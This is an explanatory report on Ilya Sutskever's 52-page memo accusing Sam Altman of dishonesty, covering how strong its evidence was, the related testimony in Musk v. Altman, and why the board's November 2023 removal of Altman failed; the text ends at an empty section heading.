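# Ilya Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's board and how lab insiders can raise concerns about their leaders

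## What was Sutskever's memo, and how did it come to be written?

In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, sent three board members a 52-page memo about the chief executive, Sam Altman. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within a week.

Most public knowledge of the memo comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, filed against OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers used the case to question the people who had removed Altman. On 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition, which was transcribed word for word. He testified before the jury on 11 May 2026.

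### The board and its power over Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. According to its articles of incorporation, one of the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), its purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of it. In a 2018 term sheet, OpenAI told prospective investors that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit alone. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor. Altman, the chief executive, said repeatedly in public that "the board can fire me", though the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, doubts that this power meant much in practice.

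Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chair. The other three, who received the memo, were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a former technology founder. Removing Altman required a majority of four votes, so they needed one of the insiders to join them.

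The board had recently shrunk. thezvi counts nine members at the start, five of them loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever. Then Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left, and the remaining directors could not agree on successors. Toner described the deadlock in her own deposition, which *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes at length. The directors had discussed adding an AI safety expert, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups and, in Toner's view, stalled.

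Existing seats were in dispute too. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest, since Quora sold a product built on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that this did not meet the board's agreed standard for a conflict, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to want an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. She had a stake in the dispute, and this is only her side of it. Her own seat came into question in October 2023, after she published an article critical of OpenAI. Sutskever considered the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her departure with Altman and testified that he supported it at one point. He sent her the memo that autumn.

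Sutskever was in an unusual position for someone complaining about his boss, because he worked under Altman as chief scientist but also helped supervise him as a director. He could call the other directors as a colleague and vote on how the board responded to his complaint. Heath infers from November 2023 text messages between Altman, Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI's chief operating officer that Sutskever also held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had not worried about losing them.

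### From conversations to screenshots

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. He answered that "planning" was the wrong word, because removal had not been feasible. He had been considering it for at least a year and waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened as a result of the departures of 2023.

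According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified at trial that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. He also confirmed that he had thought about acting for a year, and said he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, "for a long time". The deposition is more consistent with a year of thinking than a year of collecting. In it, Sutskever said he collected screenshots because the independent directors asked for them, after he had already discussed the matter with them. It seems more likely that he considered acting for a year or more and then compiled the evidence in a much shorter time, although he could not date the directors' request.

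What is known about how the talks with the directors started comes mainly from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book and published an excerpt on 28 March 2025. According to Al-Sibai's retelling in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, the directors had found out that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. (Altman's explanation, in thezvi's summary of the same article, was that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.) Not long afterwards, Sutskever telephoned Toner, which he rarely did. He didn't tell her what was on his mind, but suggested that she talk to Murati.

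Sutskever disclosed his concerns about Altman's management only after Murati had told Toner about similar ones. The independent directors later told Sutskever they had worried that he was a spy sent to test their loyalty.

Sutskever prepared the memo in response to a request for documents. He had already told all three directors what he thought of Altman, and they had expressed concern. He testified that the request "most likely" came from D'Angelo, or possibly from the three together. He could not remember the exact words, but his best recollection was that D'Angelo asked whether he had screenshots.

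Sutskever said that he got "most or all" of the screenshots from Murati. He said he was "pretty careful" about what he included and wanted to build a picture out of many small items. He thought he had probably shown Murati the finished memo, though he did not definitely remember doing so, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors.

Accounts of who wrote the memo vary slightly. Al-Sibai writes that Sutskever and Murati both sent files to the directors, while *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a report from the trial, describes him as helping to draft the memo. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed on the stand that he wrote it, as he had in the deposition. Murati was the main source, but no testimony in the public excerpts identifies her as a co-author.

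### Keeping it from Altman

Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors, leaving out the only other board members, Altman and Brockman. Asked why he had not sent it to the whole board, Sutskever said that he had been holding the discussions with the independent directors only. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The Decoder reported that Sutskever and the three independent directors agreed to act quickly and take Altman by surprise, because they expected him to do everything he could to prevent his removal.

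Sutskever sent the memo using what Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called "a form of a disappearing email". Al-Sibai identifies this as Gmail's self-destructing function, which makes a message unreadable after a set time. Sutskever used it because he was worried the memo might leak. When Molo pressed him on what harm a leak would do, Sutskever called it "a generalized concern" and did not elaborate.

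Sutskever said he wanted the directors to know about Altman's conduct, and that he thought the appropriate action was "termination". The public testimony doesn't show whether he wrote that recommendation into the memo or only held the view.

### What the 52 pages contained

Eddy went through the memo, Exhibit 19 in the lawsuit, with Sutskever, using the page numbers stamped on it for the case. She called page 529 the second page, so we can work out where the other passages she cited appear. The page numbers also come soon after those on another document from Sutskever's files, which suggests that the surviving copy was his own.

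| Page of the memo | Heading or subject | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The opening accusation against Altman | Sutskever's summary |
| 2 | Why Altman left Y Combinator and Brockman left Stripe | Murati's account |
| 4 | "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Screenshots from Murati |
| 13–14 | "Pitting People Against Each Other" | Named examples, at least one from Murati |
| 21 | The episode involving Jakub Pachocki | Events in which Sutskever took part |
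| 37 | "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Account of meetings between Murati and Altman |
| 38–39 | Murati's review of Altman | Screenshot from Murati |
| 43 | Texts between Brockman and Altman | Screenshot, which Sutskever thought came from Murati |

The DSB in the third row is the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed OpenAI's models before release. Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. Al-Sibai and thezvi, both drawing on Hagey's article, report that Altman told Murati the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review, and that Kwon denied having said so when Murati checked with him. In her deposition, as quoted by Heath, McCauley confirmed that the directors saw screenshots to that effect and that the incident was one of their reasons for dismissing Altman.

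Other passages described events from years earlier. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investment firm Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Under "Pitting People Against Each Other" he listed "Daniela versus Mira" and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Daniela and Dario Amodei had since left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. In the second example, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms. He told Eddy that, as far as he could judge, the terms were unfair and Altman should have refused them outright.

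The Pachocki episode concerned Sutskever's own job. Sutskever testified that Altman told him and Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to thezvi's summary, Altman had promised each man that he could direct the research, and this was when Sutskever began looking to replace Altman.

The section on retaliation dealt with meetings between Altman and Murati that a third employee, Diane Yoon, attended. These are probably the same meetings that Hagey describes, to which Altman brought a human resources representative for weeks, until Murati promised not to share certain information with the board.

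Sutskever also suggested people for the directors to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named Peter Welinder as a witness. He did not interview the colleagues whose experiences he described secondhand. The public excerpts of his testimony contain no questions about anything after page 43.

### The Brockman memo

Sutskever wrote a second, similar memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board as well. This memo became the subject of a separate legal dispute. During the deposition, Sutskever said that his lawyers had a copy. Molo complained that he was only then learning this. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's side had known about the memo for some time and had never asked for it.

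Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson sided with Musk in October 2025. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports his reasoning, but wrongly names Brockman as the memo's author. Hixson wrote that the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think a copy survived. He also found the memo relevant. The disappearing email had thus hidden the memo from Musk's lawyers for a time, though a copy survived.

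Sutskever resisted producing the memo. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reports that his side called it confidential and outside the agreed scope of the subpoena, and offered to let Musk's lawyers review it under strict conditions. Musk asked the court to start contempt proceedings. Hixson declined because his order had set no firm deadline, and then set one of 5 November. On 31 October the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) quotes her describing the memo as one that the board "reviewed before firing Sam Altman". Its contents remain almost entirely unknown.

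### How the documents became public

Hagey's article had reported the outline of the story six months before Sutskever's deposition, including the files of evidence, the screenshots from Murati and the self-destructing email. The deposition added sworn detail, but this was not made public immediately. Sutskever's lawyers designated the transcript "attorneys' eyes only", and when the day's questioning ended they began collecting every copy of Exhibit 19 in the room. Excerpts from the transcript came out that autumn. They skip from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300, so much of the questioning is missing, including part of Molo's examination about the memo.

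In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. The same month, The New York Times and other plaintiffs in separate copyright litigation asked for both of Sutskever's memos. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang gives OpenAI until midnight tonight to object* (2026) reproduces the judge's order, which required OpenAI to object that night or hand over the material within days. Giving the material to the plaintiffs' lawyers would not in itself make it public.

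In an April 2026 New Yorker article, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by OpenAI staff. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) names Sutskever and Dario Amodei among those who compiled them. It also quotes the reporters' description of all the memos together, not just Sutskever's 52 pages, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

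The memo is not among the trial exhibits that The Verge had listed as public by 1 May 2026. Sutskever testified ten days later, so the memo could have been released after that date. Lawyers read the passages quoted here aloud while questioning him.

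## How strong was the evidence in the memo?

The evidence was much stronger for some accusations than for others. Sutskever had taken part in some of the events, and the screenshots recorded what people had written at the time. Much of the rest reached him through one colleague, Mira Murati, and he didn't check it with the other people involved. Murati later repeated some of the main accusations under oath, and the independent directors had reasons of their own to distrust Altman. Altman denies being dishonest.

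### Two claims about earlier jobs

On the memo's second page, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "creating chaos" and "pitting people against each other". Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, had discussed this claim with Murati, who told Sutskever. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked about it in the deposition, Sutskever said he had not spoken to Lightcap or tried to verify the story with him, and agreed that the information came only from Murati.

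On the same page, Sutskever wrote that Greg Brockman had been "essentially fired" from Stripe, a payments company. This claim also came from Murati. Sutskever said he hadn't asked Brockman about it because "it didn't occur to me", and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He was hiding his talks with the independent directors from both Brockman and Altman, which gave him a practical reason not to ask, but he didn't offer that as an explanation.

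The Stripe and Y Combinator claims are the weakest publicly known parts of the memo. The Stripe claim isn't about Altman. The Y Combinator claim would matter if true, because it would suggest that Altman had behaved the same way in two organisations, but Sutskever's only evidence for it was Murati's account of a conversation.

### The GPT-4 Turbo episode

The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo is much more specific because it concerns a particular statement by Altman. Murati described the statement under oath in a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026.

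In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (DSB). She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she testified. She called this a "misalignment" and, to be safe, made sure that the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "No." Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker, which identified it as GPT-4 Turbo. This matches the memo.

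Sutskever knew much less than this in 2023. He had Murati's screenshots, but he had not spoken to Kwon. When Eddy asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he didn't know. He also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said, but his knowledge was secondhand. If Murati's testimony is right, he could have answered the first question by asking her, since she had sent the model to the DSB herself.

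Murati witnessed firsthand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not what Kwon or anyone else in the legal department had told Altman. Altman could have lied, but he could also have misread a lawyer's remark or talked to a different lawyer. Still, the company's top lawyer contradicted him on a point that affected a safety review, and there were screenshots, so the accusation did not depend on memory alone. This was enough to justify asking Altman and Kwon for an explanation. It does not prove that Altman intended to deceive Murati, and the DSB did review the model in the end.

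### Conflicting messages and rival executives

Sutskever had more direct knowledge of the episode involving Jakub Pachocki, the researcher whose role overlapped with his own. In the memo he described it as "Sam lying". He told Eddy that the lie was the conflicting messages to the two men, and she asked whether he had perceived that as lying. His lawyer objected that the questioning was "bordering on harassing the witness", and the transcript contains no answer.

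Sutskever knew what Altman had said to him, but his testimony does not show how he learned what Altman had said to Pachocki. Even if he was right about both statements, a manager can give two people incompatible answers to deceive them, to avoid an argument or because he has changed his mind. Sutskever's own authority was at stake, so he was not a neutral judge of Altman's reason. Murati's testimony makes the more damaging explanations somewhat more likely, because she described the same habit from her own experience. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

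Sutskever gave several examples to support his claim that Altman set executives against each other. Murati was the source for "Daniela versus Mira" and one of the two parties to it. Sutskever was a party to "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", but he testified that he did not know precisely what conditions Dario Amodei had set. Faulting Altman for not answering those conditions is a complaint about indecision, and it does little to support an accusation of lying. On the next page, Sutskever named Peter Welinder as a witness, but as far as Sutskever knew, neither he nor any other director ever spoke to Welinder.

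At trial, Murati backed the general claim. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she answered "yes" when asked whether Altman had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another. She said "not always" when asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023.

Murati had also complained to Altman long before the memo. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022 that she apparently shared with him. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to raise his concerns with her directly so that she did not hear them from others. This makes it hard to argue that she invented her grievances in 2023 to help remove him. But most of the document is about poor management, and in her deposition she called her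 criticism "completely management related", so it is better evidence that Altman undermined his executives than that he lied to them.

Nor did Sutskever speak to Diane Yoon, the obvious witness to the alleged retaliation against Murati.

### Is secondhand evidence unreliable?

Eddy asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to any of the people he named. "It didn't occur to me," he said again. He couldn't recall discussing the idea with the other directors and didn't know whether anyone had followed up on his suggestions to talk to McGrew and Ryder. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". When Eddy asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he said that such knowledge can be very useful, but that it is "an invitation for further investigation".

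Research on company hotlines supports the careful answer better than the first one. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University summarise their study of more than 2 million internal reports, which employees made to over 1,000 publicly traded US companies between 2004 and 2017. NAVEX Global gave them access to the reports. They explained in CFO that a firsthand report came from someone who took part in the conduct or observed it, while a secondhand report came from someone who heard about it, overheard it or came across a document.

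Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones, meaning that they investigated the claim and concluded it was true. (An abstract of *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), a Harvard Business Review article, gives the figure as "nearly twice as likely", but the lower figure is the researchers' own.) Companies with more secondhand reports also tended to have fewer lawsuits and government fines.

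Stubben and Welch suggest two reasons. People with direct knowledge may keep quiet because they were involved and fear punishment. Employees also file many petty complaints about their own treatment but rarely file them on a colleague's behalf.

However, managers decided which reports counted as substantiated. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) also describes follow-up experiments, which found that managers suspect firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest but assume that people pass on only legitimate concerns. Some of the 47.7% may therefore reflect what managers are inclined to believe, and the figure alone doesn't show how often secondhand reports are accurate.

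The figure can't be applied directly to the memo. Sutskever was in a dispute with Altman about his own job, and Murati had her own conflict with Altman, so neither was a disinterested colleague reporting someone else's problem. More importantly, managers substantiated the hotline reports after receiving them. Someone needed to check the memo's claims in a similar way, by putting them to Kwon, Yoon, Lightcap and finally Altman. It was reasonable for Sutskever to use Murati as a source, but he was wrong to skip this step, and the directors share responsibility for that.

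### Independent evidence

Counting the people who have called Altman dishonest makes the case look stronger than it is. Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited seven former OpenAI officials who said that Altman was not trustworthy. But their evidence overlaps. Murati testified about the DSB under oath, which makes her account more credible than it was in a screenshot, but it still comes from one source. Likewise, Helen Toner was describing what others had told her when she said on a 2024 podcast that executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative".

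The directors' own dealings with Altman are stronger corroboration. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. As in the DSB episode, Altman allegedly claimed a clearance that the responsible people had not given. He made the two statements to different listeners, and Toner's discovery did not depend on Murati. If both accounts are accurate, a simple misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation.

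Other incidents involved things Altman had not told the directors, including Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and his ownership of the $175 million Startup Fund, from which he said he did not benefit. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. These omissions are weaker evidence of lying than false statements, but they bear on whether Altman was open with the people who were supposed to supervise him.

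Toner and Tasha McCauley also gave general assessments at trial. Toner said that Altman was prone to "putting words in other people's mouths" to steer people, and McCauley described "a toxic culture of lying" (The Ringer, 2026). Toner also said that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

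Neither director claimed that the board had decided independently of the memo's sources. Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point, and Field reports that she said his and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. The directors already had some reason to distrust Altman, and Sutskever and Murati persuaded them that his executives had the same problem with him.

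Sutskever's doubts about Altman were also older than the memo. Molo showed the jury a message from negotiations in September 2017, in which Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement. As The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports, they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" But they were questioning Altman's motives, and Brockman later became one of his closest allies.

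### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Futurism reports that Altman said, "I believe so," and, when pressed, "I'll just amend my answer to yes." According to Daily Journal, Altman told Molo that he typically tells the truth but has told the occasional lie. He denied lying to advance his business interests. Molo also asked whether people Altman had done business with had repeatedly called him a liar, and *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* quotes his reply as "I've heard people say that."

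Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and asked whether Altman agreed with their assessments. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said, but he did not agree. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. California Insider quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

This could explain much of the evidence, including the conflicting messages to Sutskever and Pachocki. It is harder to assess for the DSB episode, because the reported answers are general and do not include Altman's version of the conversation with Murati. Molo also confronted him with his 2023 Senate testimony, in which he said he held no equity in OpenAI and did not mention an indirect interest through another company's investment. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed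 in court that he has such an interest through Y Combinator.

OpenAI argued that Musk had sued to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, xAI. Eddy questioned Sutskever as part of the company's defence and got him to concede, for one passage of the memo after another, that he had not checked what he wrote.

### What the witnesses stood to gain or lose

Almost everyone who testified about Altman's honesty had an interest in the outcome. Sutskever confirmed on the stand that his stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). He had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both facts gave him a reason to protect the company, so it is more notable that he stood by having written the memo. But he may also have had a competing interest, because he now runs his own AI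 company, Safe Superintelligence.

Murati runs another OpenAI competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, which makes it harder to dismiss her criticism as part of a campaign against him. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, and had their own decision to defend. Eddy also raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Altman had the most to lose, since Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job.

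These interests are a reason to rely more on documents than on anyone's description of Altman's character. The screenshots, the joint committee's approvals and the DSB's records could show what people said and did at the time. The public has seen very little of this material.

### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale had access to far more of the evidence. A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 announcement, WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. Sutskever testified that the firm interviewed him.

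WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal. It found that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale criticised the board for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

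The finding about safety seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony that the DSB incident was one of the board's reasons. Both can be true if the directors cared about the incident because they thought Altman had misled Murati, not because they thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. The directors had said in it that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them, so the firm accepted that this was their real reason for dismissing him. But in its published summary, the firm did not say whether they were right or discuss any of the memo's accusations individually.

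OpenAI published only this summary, not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't see whether WilmerHale asked Kwon about the DSB or what he said. The review's independence is also open to some doubt. Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if a new board that "would work with me" replaced the old one, and a committee of this new board commissioned the review. Sutskever said that he knew of no reason to question the independence of two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Based on the findings, the board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman.

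### The verdict

The trial did not resolve the matter. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, counted from when he knew, or should have known, about it. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had stopped his direct donations in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. According to Daily Journal, the judge had twice declined to end the case on this ground before trial, because the facts were disputed and she wanted the jury to decide. Law360's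 *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury accepted OpenAI's defence on both of Musk's claims against the company and its founders, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

The jurors therefore made no finding about whether Altman was honest, either with Musk or with the board. Even if Musk had sued in time, they might not have made one about the memo, because his claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose and who had profited from abandoning it. Musk's lawyers used the events of 2023 mainly to attack Altman's credibility. After the verdict, one of them, Marc Toberoff, said Musk would appeal.

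## Why did the removal of Altman fail?

The four directors who dismissed Altman had the legal power to do so and some grounds for distrusting him. But they removed him in a way that employees and investors did not accept, and the removal failed within five days.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

Field reports that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. Altman found out the next day, when he joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel. Sutskever told him that the board had fired him and would announce it shortly, and Altman asked how he could help. This account of the call comes from 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine article based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

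The board's announcement said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it but gave no details (Robison, 2023). The board also removed Greg Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company less than three hours after the news broke, according to Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO*. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that he was surprised too. He ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" as the reason for the removal.

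That weekend the directors briefly considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which would have taken over the leadership. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, though he didn't know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. The directors then spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Reuters reported that he confirmed the talks at trial, but the details come only from his recollection.

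Meanwhile, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Sutskever described a meeting, possibly the one where this ultimatum was given, at which the executives said that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

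By Sunday the board was sending mixed signals. Altman complained to Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and D'Angelo was trying to get them to agree on an arrangement, which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected. But the board then issued a statement standing by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Murati was already working to bring Altman back, and their text messages indicate that she had rehired him. When Altman asked her at about 2:30 on Monday morning whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

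The situation changed on Monday 20 November, when employees threatened in a letter to join a new Microsoft subsidiary, led by Altman and Brockman, unless the whole board resigned. Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, counted more than 500 signatures that morning. Eventually, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

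Just after midnight on Wednesday 22 November, Altman announced that he would return with a reorganised board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. In the deposition, Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why the board had given in, but the public excerpts end before his answer.

### A rushed process

Sutskever's explanation is that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had not often interacted with Toner or McCauley before they discussed Altman's management. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

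David Shrier of Imperial College London made a similar criticism at the time. He said in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that the complexity and scale of OpenAI's operations had "clearly outstripped" the directors' ability to oversee the company.

The events of the weekend support this view. The directors appointed an interim chief executive without securing her support and had to find another within three days. They discussed a merger with a competitor after the dismissal, when they had almost no time to work out whether it was possible. They also seem to have had no understanding with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and could offer OpenAI's employees jobs.

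Still, inexperience is too general an explanation to be very useful. An inexperienced board can hire lawyers and ask for advice, and Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The directors' specific failures, and the reasons for them, are more informative.

### The missing explanation

The directors gave employees very little reason to accept the decision. "Not consistently candid" could describe anything from fraud to a misunderstanding, and Lightcap's memo ruled out the most serious possibilities. The employees complained in their letter that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations. Sunday's statement was a little clearer, describing a "lack of transparency" that had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company. But it still gave no example, and by then the campaign to bring Altman back was well under way.

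It isn't clear why the directors were reluctant to explain themselves. One likely reason is that their most specific accusations came from Murati, and repeating them would have exposed her. The accusations were also unverified. If the directors had told the staff that Altman lied about a safety review, and Jason Kwon had then given a more favourable account, they would have been worse off than if they had said nothing.

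But a fuller explanation might not have been enough. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and both ended up calling for his return. Some employees would probably have accepted that Altman had misled people and still preferred him to a board they barely knew. The vague announcement is a good explanation of why the directors had so little support on the first day, but it doesn't fully explain why they lost the support they had.

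### Was the secrecy justified?

Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" was reasonable. The directors had exactly the four votes they needed, and they would have lost their majority if Toner had left, as Altman and Sutskever had discussed that autumn, and an ally of Altman had replaced her. Altman could also have tried to change Sutskever's mind, and Sutskever did change sides within three days, after executives and employees put pressure on the board. Toner testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight and manipulated its processes, so she had reason to expect him to do so again.

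The speed of Altman's return is further evidence that he could mobilise powerful people. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning he and Murati exchanged 78 text messages about getting him reinstated, while Nadella negotiated on his side.

But secrecy also kept the directors from finding out how others would react. Reuters reports that Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. Hagey had written that Sutskever expected employees to cheer the dismissal. In the deposition he denied this and said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgement for someone who had helped found the company and worked there for eight years. A few careful conversations with senior colleagues might have corrected it, although any of them could have told Altman.

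Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about the Y Combinator claim. When Lightcap wrote to reassure the staff the day after the dismissal, he knew too little to defend the board, even if he had wanted to.

The case for secrecy is much stronger before the vote than after it, because Altman could no longer stop the directors from discussing his dismissal once they had voted. They could have announced an outside investigation that day and told the executives privately what it would examine. Or they could have suspended Altman while investigators interviewed the witnesses. Either course would have given employees a reason to wait, though Altman and Microsoft might have fought a suspension as hard as they fought the dismissal.

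### Witnesses who changed sides

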